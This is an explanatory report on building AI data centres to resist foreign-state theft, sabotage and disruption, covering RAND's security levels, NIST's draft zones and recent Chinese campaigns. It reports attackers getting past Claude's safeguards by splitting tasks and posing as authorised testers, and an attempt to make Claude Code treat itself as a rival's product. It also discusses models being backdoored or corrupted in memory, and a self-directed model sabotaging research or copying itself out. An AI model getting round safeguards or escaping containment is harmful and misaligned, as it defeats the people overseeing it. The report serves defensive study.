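# Building AI data centres to withstand attack by foreign states

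## What an AI data centre contains and how attackers and defences are graded

An AI data centre is a facility where companies train artificial intelligence models or run them for users. It contains accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do the arithmetic, and fast networks that let many of these chips work on one problem together. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the clusters behind the leading models contain hundreds of thousands of these chips. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has that file can run the model and change it.

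Foreign governments have obvious reasons to steal the file, corrupt it, or shut down the site that uses it. For the past few years, engineers, former intelligence officials and standards bodies have been working out how to build such a site so that a government's own hackers and spies fail, or at least need far more resources to succeed. Much of the argument is about timing, because some protections have to be designed into the building and the chips years before the first model arrives.

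### The four zones and what lies around them

The US government's AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes such standards, published a first draft analysis in July 2026. The draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), divides a facility into four zones, adapting a scheme from earlier NIST work on scientific supercomputers.

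A user's question enters through the access zone, where an AI gateway filters it, picks a server to answer it and often logs the question and reply. Administrators log in through the same zone, and machines called data transfer nodes move large datasets in and out. A scientific supercomputer also has an access zone, but it mostly serves a known set of researchers. An AI data centre that sells its models to the public must accept requests from strangers around the clock, and Guo and Tomlinson judge its access zone more exposed.

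From the gateway the request goes to the computing zone, the rows of servers that hold the accelerators. One kind of link connects accelerators within a rack (NVLink is Nvidia's version) and another connects the racks, so that the whole hall can work as a single machine. To produce each word or fragment of a word, each accelerator has to read the model's weights from its own high-bandwidth memory, right beside the processor. This matters for security because an operator can encrypt the weights in storage, but the chips need them in readable form whenever the model is running.

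The data storage zone holds the datasets, the finished weights and the checkpoints. Checkpoints are copies of a partly trained model that the system saves at intervals so that a crash does not erase weeks of work, but each one is another copy to protect.

In the management zone, administrators configure the machines, schedule jobs and watch for problems. Each server's motherboard has a small separate processor, the baseboard management controller, which lets an administrator restart the server, update its firmware (the built-in software that starts the hardware) and change how it boots, whatever the main operating system is doing. An intruder with those powers would operate at a lower level than most of the software defences in the rest of the facility.

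In their draft, Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling plant, the suppliers and the staff to a companion effort. *Securing AI Data Center*, NIST's announcement of a July 2026 workshop, lists most of these among the topics for the wider standards work.

A state can reach parts of a data centre that an ordinary criminal hacker rarely gets near: the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff. The perimeter consists of the fence, gates and guards. The building includes the walls, doors and every hole where a pipe or cable passes through, and its construction determines how far outside it someone could pick up stray signals from the equipment. Power and cooling run on operational technology (OT), the controllers that open valves, start generators and set pump speeds. Suppliers deliver chips, cables, cooling units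 and power equipment, and IAPS warns that an attacker can tamper with any of these before installation. Engineers, technicians, cleaners and contractors all have some degree of access.

### What there is to steal, spoil or stop

*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, the Foundation for American Innovation's survey of existing standards, lists the model weights, the developer's algorithms and the training data as the valuable assets in an AI data centre. The running service is also a valuable asset.

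Most of the literature focuses mainly on the weights because a thief who takes them avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model, as the American research organisation RAND (2024) explained in its report on protecting them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while RAND estimated at the time that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The size of the weights gives the defender some help. They run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or read them out over a telephone, and moving them off the site takes time and bandwidth that monitoring may detect.

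Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that go into a model, are much less bulky. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group working on defences against the strongest states. In *Security* (2025), a conference talk, Thiergart pointed out that such a secret can amount to a couple of lines of code. An engineer can memorise it and walk out of the building. Much of the training data comes from public web pages or commercial aggregators, so the developer never had exclusive control of it, although collecting and cleaning a good dataset is expensive. An attacker may well gain more by tampering with the data than by copying it. The service is valuable because it answers customers and keeps training runs going, and it becomes more valuable as laboratories come to rely on their own models for research.

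Attackers can do three kinds of harm to these assets. Theft means copying something secret, sabotage means altering something so that it works badly or works for somebody else, and disruption means stopping it from working. The defender's matching goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a set of draft requirements, adopts all three.

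Theft has the clearest precedents. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the internet in March 2023, and those of a model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. RAND counts at least one of these, and arguably both, as the irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. Neither leak is known to have been the work of a foreign state, but the loss was as permanent as if it had been, since nobody can recall a file once copies are circulating. Thiergart adds that a thief can remove the developer's safety training from a stolen model.

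The best example of sabotage comes from research. Rowhammer is a family of attacks in which a program accesses memory in a pattern that flips bits it isn't permitted to change. Guo and Tomlinson cite work that extended the technique to GPUs and substantially lowered a model's accuracy by altering it in memory. In a large cluster, a careful saboteur could hide such an attack among ordinary chip faults. Guo and Tomlinson describe one such fault, silent data corruption, in which a defective accelerator that passed factory tests returns a wrong result without raising an alarm. Thiergart worries that slow, covert damage of this kind could use up a laboratory's resources and set it well behind a rival.

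RAND cites estimates that NotPetya, malicious software that wiped the computers it reached in 2017, cost the organisations it hit more than $10 billion in total. It did not target AI facilities, but these have an extra weakness because their densely packed accelerators soon overheat once the cooling stops. Guo and Tomlinson note that an attack on power or cooling controls can bring down a service. Small initial damage can also be enough, since the failure of a single server can set off a cascade that halts a training run of several weeks. At this scale, hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly.

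### How RAND grades attackers

Whether a site is secure depends on who is attacking it, and before 2024 AI companies and governments had no common scale for rating security against different attackers. To create one, RAND's team interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists, staff of frontier AI companies and experts on insider threats, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights, in nine categories.

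Some of the vectors are familiar, such as stolen passwords and out-of-date software. Companies seldom plan for others, such as bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate, armed break-in and military takeover. Attackers have already used the great majority of the 38. By a simple count, 15 fall under physical entry, suppliers or the recruitment of people, so they mostly run through the parts of a facility that NIST's four zones leave out.

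RAND sorted attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. An attacker's resources define its grade, and the descriptions of typical attackers are only illustrations.

| Grade | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
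| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but real access |
| OC4 | Leading state group on a standard operation | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5 | Most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access developed over decades |

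The dollar figures can mislead because a state that already has a stock of undisclosed software flaws and a trained team pays very little extra to attack a new target. RAND therefore warns against judging an attack by what it would cost to mount from scratch. The top cyber powers can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful of operations that a government cares about most. A laboratory choosing which of these two grades to defend against therefore has to guess how high a priority it is for a foreign government.

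Experts then rated, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with ordinary security products. Eight of the 38 vectors scored as likely infeasible for every attacker up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that plans only for criminals can reasonably ignore those eight, which is why many companies have never considered them.

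The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 but much less about OC4 and OC5, the top of the scale. Side-channel attacks, which read secrets from a machine's emissions, power use or timing, drew some of the most varied answers. Public evidence cannot resolve these disagreements, because many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never been made public. RAND thought it plausible that its assessments understate the threat.

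### What the security levels promise

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the attacker grades, so a system at SL3 should stop an OC3 attacker. RAND's benchmark for each level lists the minimum measures a system would probably need. RAND assigns each measure to the lowest level whose matching attacker could carry out the attack that the measure blocks. SL1 and SL2 amount to competent modern practice, and SL2 does not cover disloyal insiders.

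A system at SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders, but there is no assurance that it can stop a state's professional hackers. Its operators keep the weights on dedicated machines under central control, let authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder, and maintain two independent layers of defence.

SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by the leading state groups. RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, so the benchmark includes hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data, and confidential computing, which keeps data unreadable to the machine's operator during processing. The number of independent layers rises to four. An attacker who keeps trying may still succeed. If a defence stopped 95 per cent of such operations, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of it stopping all of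 twenty independent attempts would be 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. The attacker would therefore have about a 64 per cent chance of getting through at least once. RAND attaches no percentages to its levels, but it cautions that repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success.

RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying only that one "could plausibly" claim such a system would defeat most of the operations to which the strongest states give top priority. Except for production use, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. Everyone who enters is supervised, and there are eight independent layers of security. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed about what security could achieve in principle, with some thinking the SL3 measures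 were enough against any attacker and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

All five levels concern only the theft of weights. RAND left algorithmic insights, training data, sabotage and disruption to others. SL5 puts security ahead of availability. If a critical service breaks, engineers are not allowed to plug an outside device into the isolated network to find the fault. A site could in principle meet SL5 and still be easy to switch off. RAND also mostly assumed a foreign thief working in secret, and warned that a company whose own government spies on domestic firms faces a much harder task.

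The scale remains in use nonetheless. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints RAND's attacker grades and levels and extends them to a new asset. Nevo, lead author on the 2024 report, has since proposed a national effort to reach the top level (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*), and a NIST workshop agenda (2026) includes one talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and another on SL5. In May 2025 Thiergart informally guessed that most frontier laboratories were somewhere between SL2 and SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. That guess is now well over a year old, and no laboratory had published anything to check it against.

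### Security by design

Security by design means setting a system's security requirements before building it, so that its structure enforces them. The idea entered government policy through software. In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in several allied countries urged software makers to stop leaving security to their customers. For example, the agencies wanted products that had no default passwords and were written in programming languages that prevent whole classes of memory error. When the manufacturer makes such a change, it protects every customer, including those who wouldn't have installed a patch.

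Guo and Tomlinson apply the principle to AI data centres, where they expect it to lower the cost of later repairs and the risk of a breach. They pair it with verification by design, which means planning tests and compliance checks from the earliest stages. Their argument is brief and would apply to almost any computer system. The argument is stronger for buildings and chips, because some of their protections are too expensive to add later. An operator can still tighten passwords, shorten access lists or install better monitoring once a facility is running.

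Electronic equipment gives off faint radio and electrical signals, which shielding helps contain. Engineers call such countermeasures TEMPEST. A shielded room must be fully enclosed, with no gaps in the walls, floor or ceiling, and every duct, pipe and power line that crosses the boundary needs its own treatment. Shielding an empty shell is a construction job, but shielding a hall full of working accelerators could mean shutting down the machines, moving them out and rerouting the plumbing.

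Room layout is nearly as permanent. If a technician has to walk past the servers that hold the weights to reach a pump, everyone who services that pump will need vetting or an escort for the life of the building. An architect can avoid this by adding a wall and a second entrance.

Chips are the hardest part of a data centre to change later. An accelerator needs circuits and factory-installed keys to prove what software it is running or to block the host server from accessing its memory, and a data centre operator cannot add these after manufacture. Thiergart and colleagues observe that such features take years to develop and that customers can influence them only while the vendor is still planning the architecture.

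IAPS, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, likewise found that early security measures are simpler and cheaper than retrofits, and sometimes the only option. It also found that operators are building at an unprecedented rate, with capital spending in the United States up 40 per cent between 2022 and 2024. At many of those sites, operators will commit to wall designs and chip orders before any standard exists. Committing early also carries a risk, because a company may spend heavily on shielding and still lose its model weights through a supplier or an employee.

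The slides of *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026) outline a way to reduce the risk in such choices. Designers start with the losses they cannot accept, whereas a conventional plan starts with a list of threats and adds a control for each. They sketch a generic facility, remove every process step and feature it can do without, and only then define the constraints on what remains. They treat the system's availability, its connections, the movement of materials and the presence of people inside as design choices. At that stage, removing a network link or a task that brings staff into the server hall only requires changing the drawing.

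## What foreign states have done in cyberspace so far

Most published cases of state hacking related to AI concern China, and most accounts of them come from US agencies or from companies that sell AI models or security products. These sources are close to the attacks but have an interest in how the public sees them, and the Chinese government rejects their accusations. In the best-documented cases, the attackers targeted the answers that models give, the people who work on AI policy, and the utilities and networks that data centres depend on. None of these cases involved a break-in at an AI data centre, so designers have to infer the threat to the building from attacks on other targets.

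### Copying a model's abilities

A company can copy much of what a rival's model does without access to the model's weights. It sends the model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it on their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the six have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and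 xAI's Grok, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

A billion tokens of English text take up about four gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model's weights. A limit on outgoing data that makes weights slow to steal would therefore do little to prevent distillation, especially since the service exists to send out answers.

The agencies accuse Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of output from Claude Fable 5, and Z.AI of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. They say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its own software work and tried to trick it into treating itself as a MiniMax product. They also argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

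The companies reached the models through the developers' own programming interfaces, cloud providers that offer the same models, and aggregators that hide who the user is. They also used "transfer stations", a grey market of proxies that get round the American companies' geographic restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. When an American company blocked one route, software switched the requests to another. The distillers also checked the quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures.

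The agencies wrote that the extraction took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than that Beijing ordered it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as one that political leaders tacitly encourage but do not direct. Such a campaign would not need an attacker high on RAND's scale, since it takes accounts, money and persistence but no secret software flaws.

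Before the US government accused China of campaigns to steal AI secrets, OpenAI and Anthropic had both blamed Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, earlier in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The companies and the government may be relying partly on the same account records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

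The advisory also contains a dating error. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But both came out after that period, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and the agencies themselves date R1's release to early 2025. DeepSeek did update R1 and V3 later, which may explain part of the mismatch, but the stated period cannot be right. The error does not refute the general charge, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the advisory's details.

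China's commerce ministry responded the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It called the allegations baseless in fact and in law, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and pointed out that American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also called the geographic restrictions in American user agreements unfair and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The ministry had taken a similar position in July, after the release of Kimi K3, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group that published the July statement in English, noted that the ministry flatly denied Chinese firms had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread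 in both countries.

Much of the dispute is about permission. Chinese developers release many of their models openly, whereas the American companies sell access on terms that the advisory accuses the six of breaking. CyberScoop adds that American AI companies themselves face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations over the material they trained on.

Defences against distillation belong at the AI gateway in the access zone. NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to look for accounts with usage out of proportion to their subscription, and for new accounts that run at maximum volume from the start. They also suggest slightly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and comparing records with other developers and cloud providers, since a campaign spread over several platforms may look ordinary on each one.

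### Spying on people who work on AI

Since at least April 2025, a group that the American email-security company Proofpoint calls TA419 and considers aligned with China has been trying to steal passwords from staff at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan. Proofpoint published the first report on the group, *Hallucinating Credibility*, on 1 October 2026.

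In February 2026, suspected Chinese hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. In the subject line, they asked for feedback on the military use of Claude, according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026). From 8 July they posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office, and later as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the opening messages were harmless invitations to join an invented advisory committee or to help with a Senate report on AI export controls.

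Anyone who replied received a link to a fake Microsoft login page. The page passed whatever the victim typed to the real Microsoft service and kept the resulting logged-in session, so one-time codes gave no protection. Proofpoint recommends passkeys, which block this attack because the user's device will only use a passkey with the genuine website.

Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware, its servers and its choice of targets, which fits the known priorities of Chinese intelligence. That fit is suggestive but not conclusive, since other governments would also like to know where American export controls are heading. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) reports that Reuters independently found one of the targets, former White House official Alex Engler. He thought the invitation from "Parker" felt slightly off and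 discovered the impersonation by asking others in the field. His account confirms the emails but not who sent them. The Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Beijing has long denied carrying out cyber espionage.

The recent campaign had fewer than ten targets, and Proofpoint thought it pointed to an interest in US policymaking "rather than technology theft alone", so it is poor evidence that anyone was trying to steal model weights. But the method would work just as well on an engineer who administers a cluster. A laboratory cannot stop its staff from receiving plausible emails, but it can build the management zone so that a stolen email session does not give access to it. A government can also recruit people instead of deceiving them. An insider, such as the former Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets, does not need a fake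 login page to get access.

### Hidden access to infrastructure

Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to a network in peacetime so that it can be disrupted later. The hacking group best known for this is Volt Typhoon, which the US government and its allies attribute to the Chinese state. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the start of its intrusions in the mainland United States and Guam to mid-2021. In May 2023 Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

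By February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI were more certain, judging with high confidence in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that the group was trying to get from office networks into operational technology. The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. The agencies had directly investigated some of the break-ins, and found signs that the hackers had kept access to certain networks for at least five years. That would put the earliest intrusions well before Bamber and Shelley's starting date.

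The agencies inferred the purpose from the hackers' behaviour. Volt Typhoon's members collected administrators' passwords and studied the network, whereas spies would normally copy documents. The hackers then did very little except return, sometimes over several years, to make sure they still had working passwords. At one organisation they probably copied the central password database from three servers over four years. They mostly used the victims' own administrative tools, which left few traces for security software to find.

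In some networks this let them reach control systems. The agencies say such access would allow the hackers to cause disruptions, for example by manipulating the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of server rooms, or energy and water controls. In one confirmed case the hackers had moved onto a control system and could have reached another.

The agencies describe what Volt Typhoon could have done with its access. Their fear that it would do so in a conflict is a judgement about its intentions. A government might also want such access as a threat to hold in reserve, or to learn how a rival's grid works. The motive makes little difference to the network's owner, because the same access would serve all of these purposes.

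American action has not removed Volt Typhoon. In early 2024 the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted the KV Botnet, hijacked routers that the group used to hide the origin of its traffic. The group then relied more heavily on a replacement that Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, calls Silent Train. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group can assemble a new chain of hijacked devices in less than two minutes, and that sessions last about four hours on average. A list of known hostile addresses is of little use against a network that changes this fast.

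Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, including telecoms providers, defence contractors, IT firms, and energy and water companies. Its researchers warn that this is not a full count. Several of the previously unknown flaws that the hacking group exploited were in tools for managing many machines or network devices from one place. Such tools attract intruders because one break-in can give access to many systems. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites sources who said the operation had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

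In April 2026 CISA and partners in Britain, Germany, Japan and elsewhere warned of covert networks that two Chinese groups, Volt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon, used for spying and data theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). On 26 August US agencies issued a further warning, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), and the Justice Department seized the web domains behind QTFY's scanning and relay systems.

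*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) says that QTFY worked for a Chinese contractor that served both the People's Liberation Army and the Ministry of State Security. The group was active between May 2018 and June 2026 and broke into Department of Energy laboratories in September 2024. Such contractors make it harder to sort operations by attacker, because the same team and equipment may serve an intelligence service one month and the military the next.

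### Why data centres and their power suppliers are exposed

The published victim lists are organised by sector and do not list AI data centres separately, so the risk to them has to be inferred. The inference is fairly direct, because AI data centres rely on the same kinds of controllers that Volt Typhoon tried to reach. An intruder who controlled the pumps or ventilation could halt a training run without accessing a server.

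In October 2026 attackers got into the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of supermarkets in France and raised the temperature, forcing the affected shops to throw away stock. *Data Center Security* (2026), a note for data centre developers by the law firm WilmerHale, recounts the case without attributing it to any state. The note also lists cooling systems, building-management software and connections to vendors among the things that foreign adversaries may attack. Physical attacks also threaten the running of a site, as drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf showed in March 2026.

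A manufacturer that services a data centre's chillers or generators remotely needs a connection into the site, and an attacker who breaches the manufacturer's network could use that connection to get in. A large laboratory with an excellent security team may still buy cooling maintenance from a company with a single IT technician. CISA, NSA and FBI found that some of Volt Typhoon's victims were smaller organisations with limited security that provided critical services to larger ones.

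The electricity supply is harder still to protect, because the data centre's operator does not control it. The operator can decide which of its own controllers connect to a network, but it can't inspect the utility's control room. Large AI sites also draw so much power that they depend on particular substations and lines, which an attacker could study in advance.

WilmerHale advises developers to find out, before buying power, cooling and control equipment, where it comes from, who writes and updates its software, and which systems could communicate with the outside. Developers can make the answers a condition of the contract during planning, but getting them once a site is running may mean opening every cabinet.

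In the SolarWinds case, a Russian state-linked group compromised dozens of organisations around the world through a supplier's software rather than an equipment maker's remote connection. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents, which published the study by Bamber and Shelley, counts it among its major incidents. The case matters because the rest of the record deals almost entirely with China, and a requirement based on one country's methods might miss another's.

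### AI as a tool for the attackers

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had caught hackers using Claude Code to run an espionage campaign. It judged with high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from exploring the networks to sorting the stolen data, while people made a handful of decisions at key points.

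The hackers got round Claude's safeguards by breaking the job into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm doing authorised tests. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work. The evidence came from Anthropic's own records of customer requests, and the company published little that outsiders could use to check the attribution.

In July 2026 a similar attack hit Taiwan's government. The Israeli security firm Dream described it as the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government, although government agencies had already been among the targets in Anthropic's case. According to Lee, up to eight AI agents worked over four days to map 21 government systems, break into at least 85 accounts and take more than 2,500 personnel records, before turning to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Here too the attackers got past the model's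 safeguards by calling the operation an authorised test. Lee considers the attack part of the Chinese campaign against Taiwan, but Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion and did not say who was responsible.

Dream could not work out which model the attackers had used. Anthropic could watch the intruders who used Claude, because it could read the server logs, and it could close their accounts. A group that runs an open model on its own machines leaves no such record with a provider. Lee argues that this will make Chinese operations harder to trace, and cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which found that state-affiliated Chinese groups more than doubled their volume of attacks after handing reconnaissance and malware development to DeepSeek and other open models. Lee's article is an opinion piece, and the number of attacks is little evidence of how good they are. Taiwan's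 security bureau logged 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2025, and nearly all of those must have been trivial.

The number of attacks still matters to a defender. If a site stops 95 per cent of serious operations, doubling the attempts from 20 to 40 cuts its chance of stopping them all from about 36 per cent to about 13 per cent. These figures are illustrative and assume that each attempt is independent and that AI adds serious operations as well as trivial ones. RAND's attacker grades also depend heavily on the number of skilled people a government can spare for an operation. If AI agents can do most of those people's work, a state can treat more targets as priorities and may find it worth attacking a laboratory that once seemed too minor for such an effort.

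### Whether a state has stolen a leading model's weights

No government or laboratory appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The September advisory accuses the six Chinese companies of collecting model outputs. TA419 wanted email accounts, and Volt Typhoon wanted passwords and lasting access.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. The public would learn of a theft only if the victim noticed it, investigators traced it to a government, and someone decided to publish. Volt Typhoon stayed in some networks for at least five years, and QTFY had been operating for eight when the Justice Department seized its domains. RAND's interviewees likewise said that such attacks rarely become public.

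The lack of a publicly confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened if most thefts would stay secret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has stolen such weights, and a 20 per cent chance that a theft would have been publicly confirmed by now. The chance of a theft that stays secret is then 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 per cent, and the chance of no theft is 70 per cent. Given that nobody has confirmed one, the probability of a theft falls only from 30 to about 26 per cent (24 divided by 94). If confirmation were nearly certain, the lack of it would almost rule out a theft, so the answer depends mostly on how well laboratories would detect a theft and how willing they would be to admit it.

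The distillation campaigns are a little evidence that Claude's weights have not been stolen. A company that had the weights could question the model on its own machines, without proxies, shared subscriptions or checks for doctored answers. But an intelligence service could hold stolen weights without giving them to a commercial firm, and a firm with an old model's weights might still want a newer model's answers.

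The absence of a confirmed theft of model weights does not show that present defences work. Attackers may have found it cheaper to buy a model's answers and train their own models on them, which is called distillation, or to use open models. If American companies become better at blocking distillation, the weights will become more attractive to steal. The case for protecting them therefore has to rest on their value and on what states have already done elsewhere, not on a known theft.

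The table sets each type of operation beside the design requirement that it implies for an AI data centre.

| Type of operation | Public case | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Copying abilities through the public service | Six Chinese companies, according to NSA, CISA and FBI | A gateway that tracks use by each customer, links related accounts and can limit or alter answers |
| Deceiving people to steal their logins | TA419, according to Proofpoint | Passkeys for all staff, and no route from email or office accounts to the management zone |
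| Covert entry through network devices and management tools | Silent Train, as Kapko reports | Few devices facing the internet, and administrative systems that outsiders cannot reach |
| Pre-positioning in control systems | Volt Typhoon, according to CISA, NSA and FBI | Power and cooling controls on a separate network, with their own passwords and a way to run them by hand |
| Hidden access to utilities | Utilities affected by Volt Typhoon, as DiMolfetta reports | Backup power and cooling that work without the utility or its network |
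| Attack through a supplier | SolarWinds | Checks on the origin of equipment and on every update before installation |
| Intrusion run largely by AI agents | Anthropic's 2025 case and the 2026 attack on Taiwan | Barriers that hold without waiting for a person to respond, and automatic detection |
| Theft of weights | No publicly confirmed state case | Few copies, a hardware limit on outgoing data, and logs that an intruder cannot erase |

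## The case for building to stop the strongest states

The SL5 Task Force and Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on the security levels, both think that a laboratory that waits for a confirmed theft before preparing for the most capable governments will be years too late. The Task Force wants frontier laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. Nevo wants the US government to run an urgent national effort to reach the same level.

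The Task Force started in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. When it published its draft SL5 Standard a year later, about 100 people were doing its technical work, including security engineers from frontier laboratories, government specialists and staff from companies that rent out data centre space. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, but add that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

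### Why the work would have to start now

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard mainly for a laboratory that is close to fully automating its own AI research. They cite two forecasts that this could happen soon. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor without human help. Thiergart and colleagues argue that at that stage a model is worth more for the research it does inside the laboratory than as a product sold to customers. A rival government would have strong reasons to steal such a model, or to stop the laboratory from using it.

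The attacker they have in mind is RAND's top grade, OC5, with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

In the 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that security would still matter if Chinese laboratories caught up without stealing models, because sabotage would then become a greater threat. Once models do much of the work of improving models, each advance may speed up the next, and two equally advanced laboratories would each gain a great deal from slowing the other down. If, for illustration, research output doubled every three months, a laboratory that lost six months to sabotage would return with a quarter of its rival's output. Thiergart is unsure how long a victim would have to recover, and suggests it could be months, weeks or days.

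The Task Force also worries about the models themselves. A model that pursued its own goals might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the building, so Thiergart and colleagues treat it as a new kind of insider threat. They expect most defences against a foreign state to help against such a model too, and have left measures specific to this danger for a later draft. Thiergart thinks strong containment could delay a superintelligent system's escape, but does not believe any design could hold one indefinitely.

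These arguments force a decision today only because SL5 is slow to install. The first draft covers only the slow parts, such as buildings, chips and the organisation that runs them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want laboratories to prepare these parts now and decide later whether to use them, which they and Nevo call optionality. Suppose a secure site takes three years to build and a laboratory gets one year's warning that it needs one. If the laboratory starts building then, it will go two years without the protection it needs. If the site already exists and takes six months to switch on, it will be ready six months early.

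The work looks late if the forecast that makes it urgent is right. Amodei's forecast ranged from early 2027 to early 2028, while the Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Its organisers conceded in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI research has become automated. Thiergart thought in 2025 that the effort was already "about three years late" but could still make attacks much more expensive. Starting the slow work now therefore makes sense if AI advances somewhat more slowly than forecast, or if the defences are useful before they are finished. Otherwise, a laboratory would do better to spend the money on measures it can install within months.

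### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo argues that companies left to themselves will not pay for security that can stop the strongest states, because they would bear only part of the harm from a breach. For example, a foreign state might plant a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, and the developer's peacetime profits would not suffer. Spending on security also puts a company at a disadvantage to competitors that don't.

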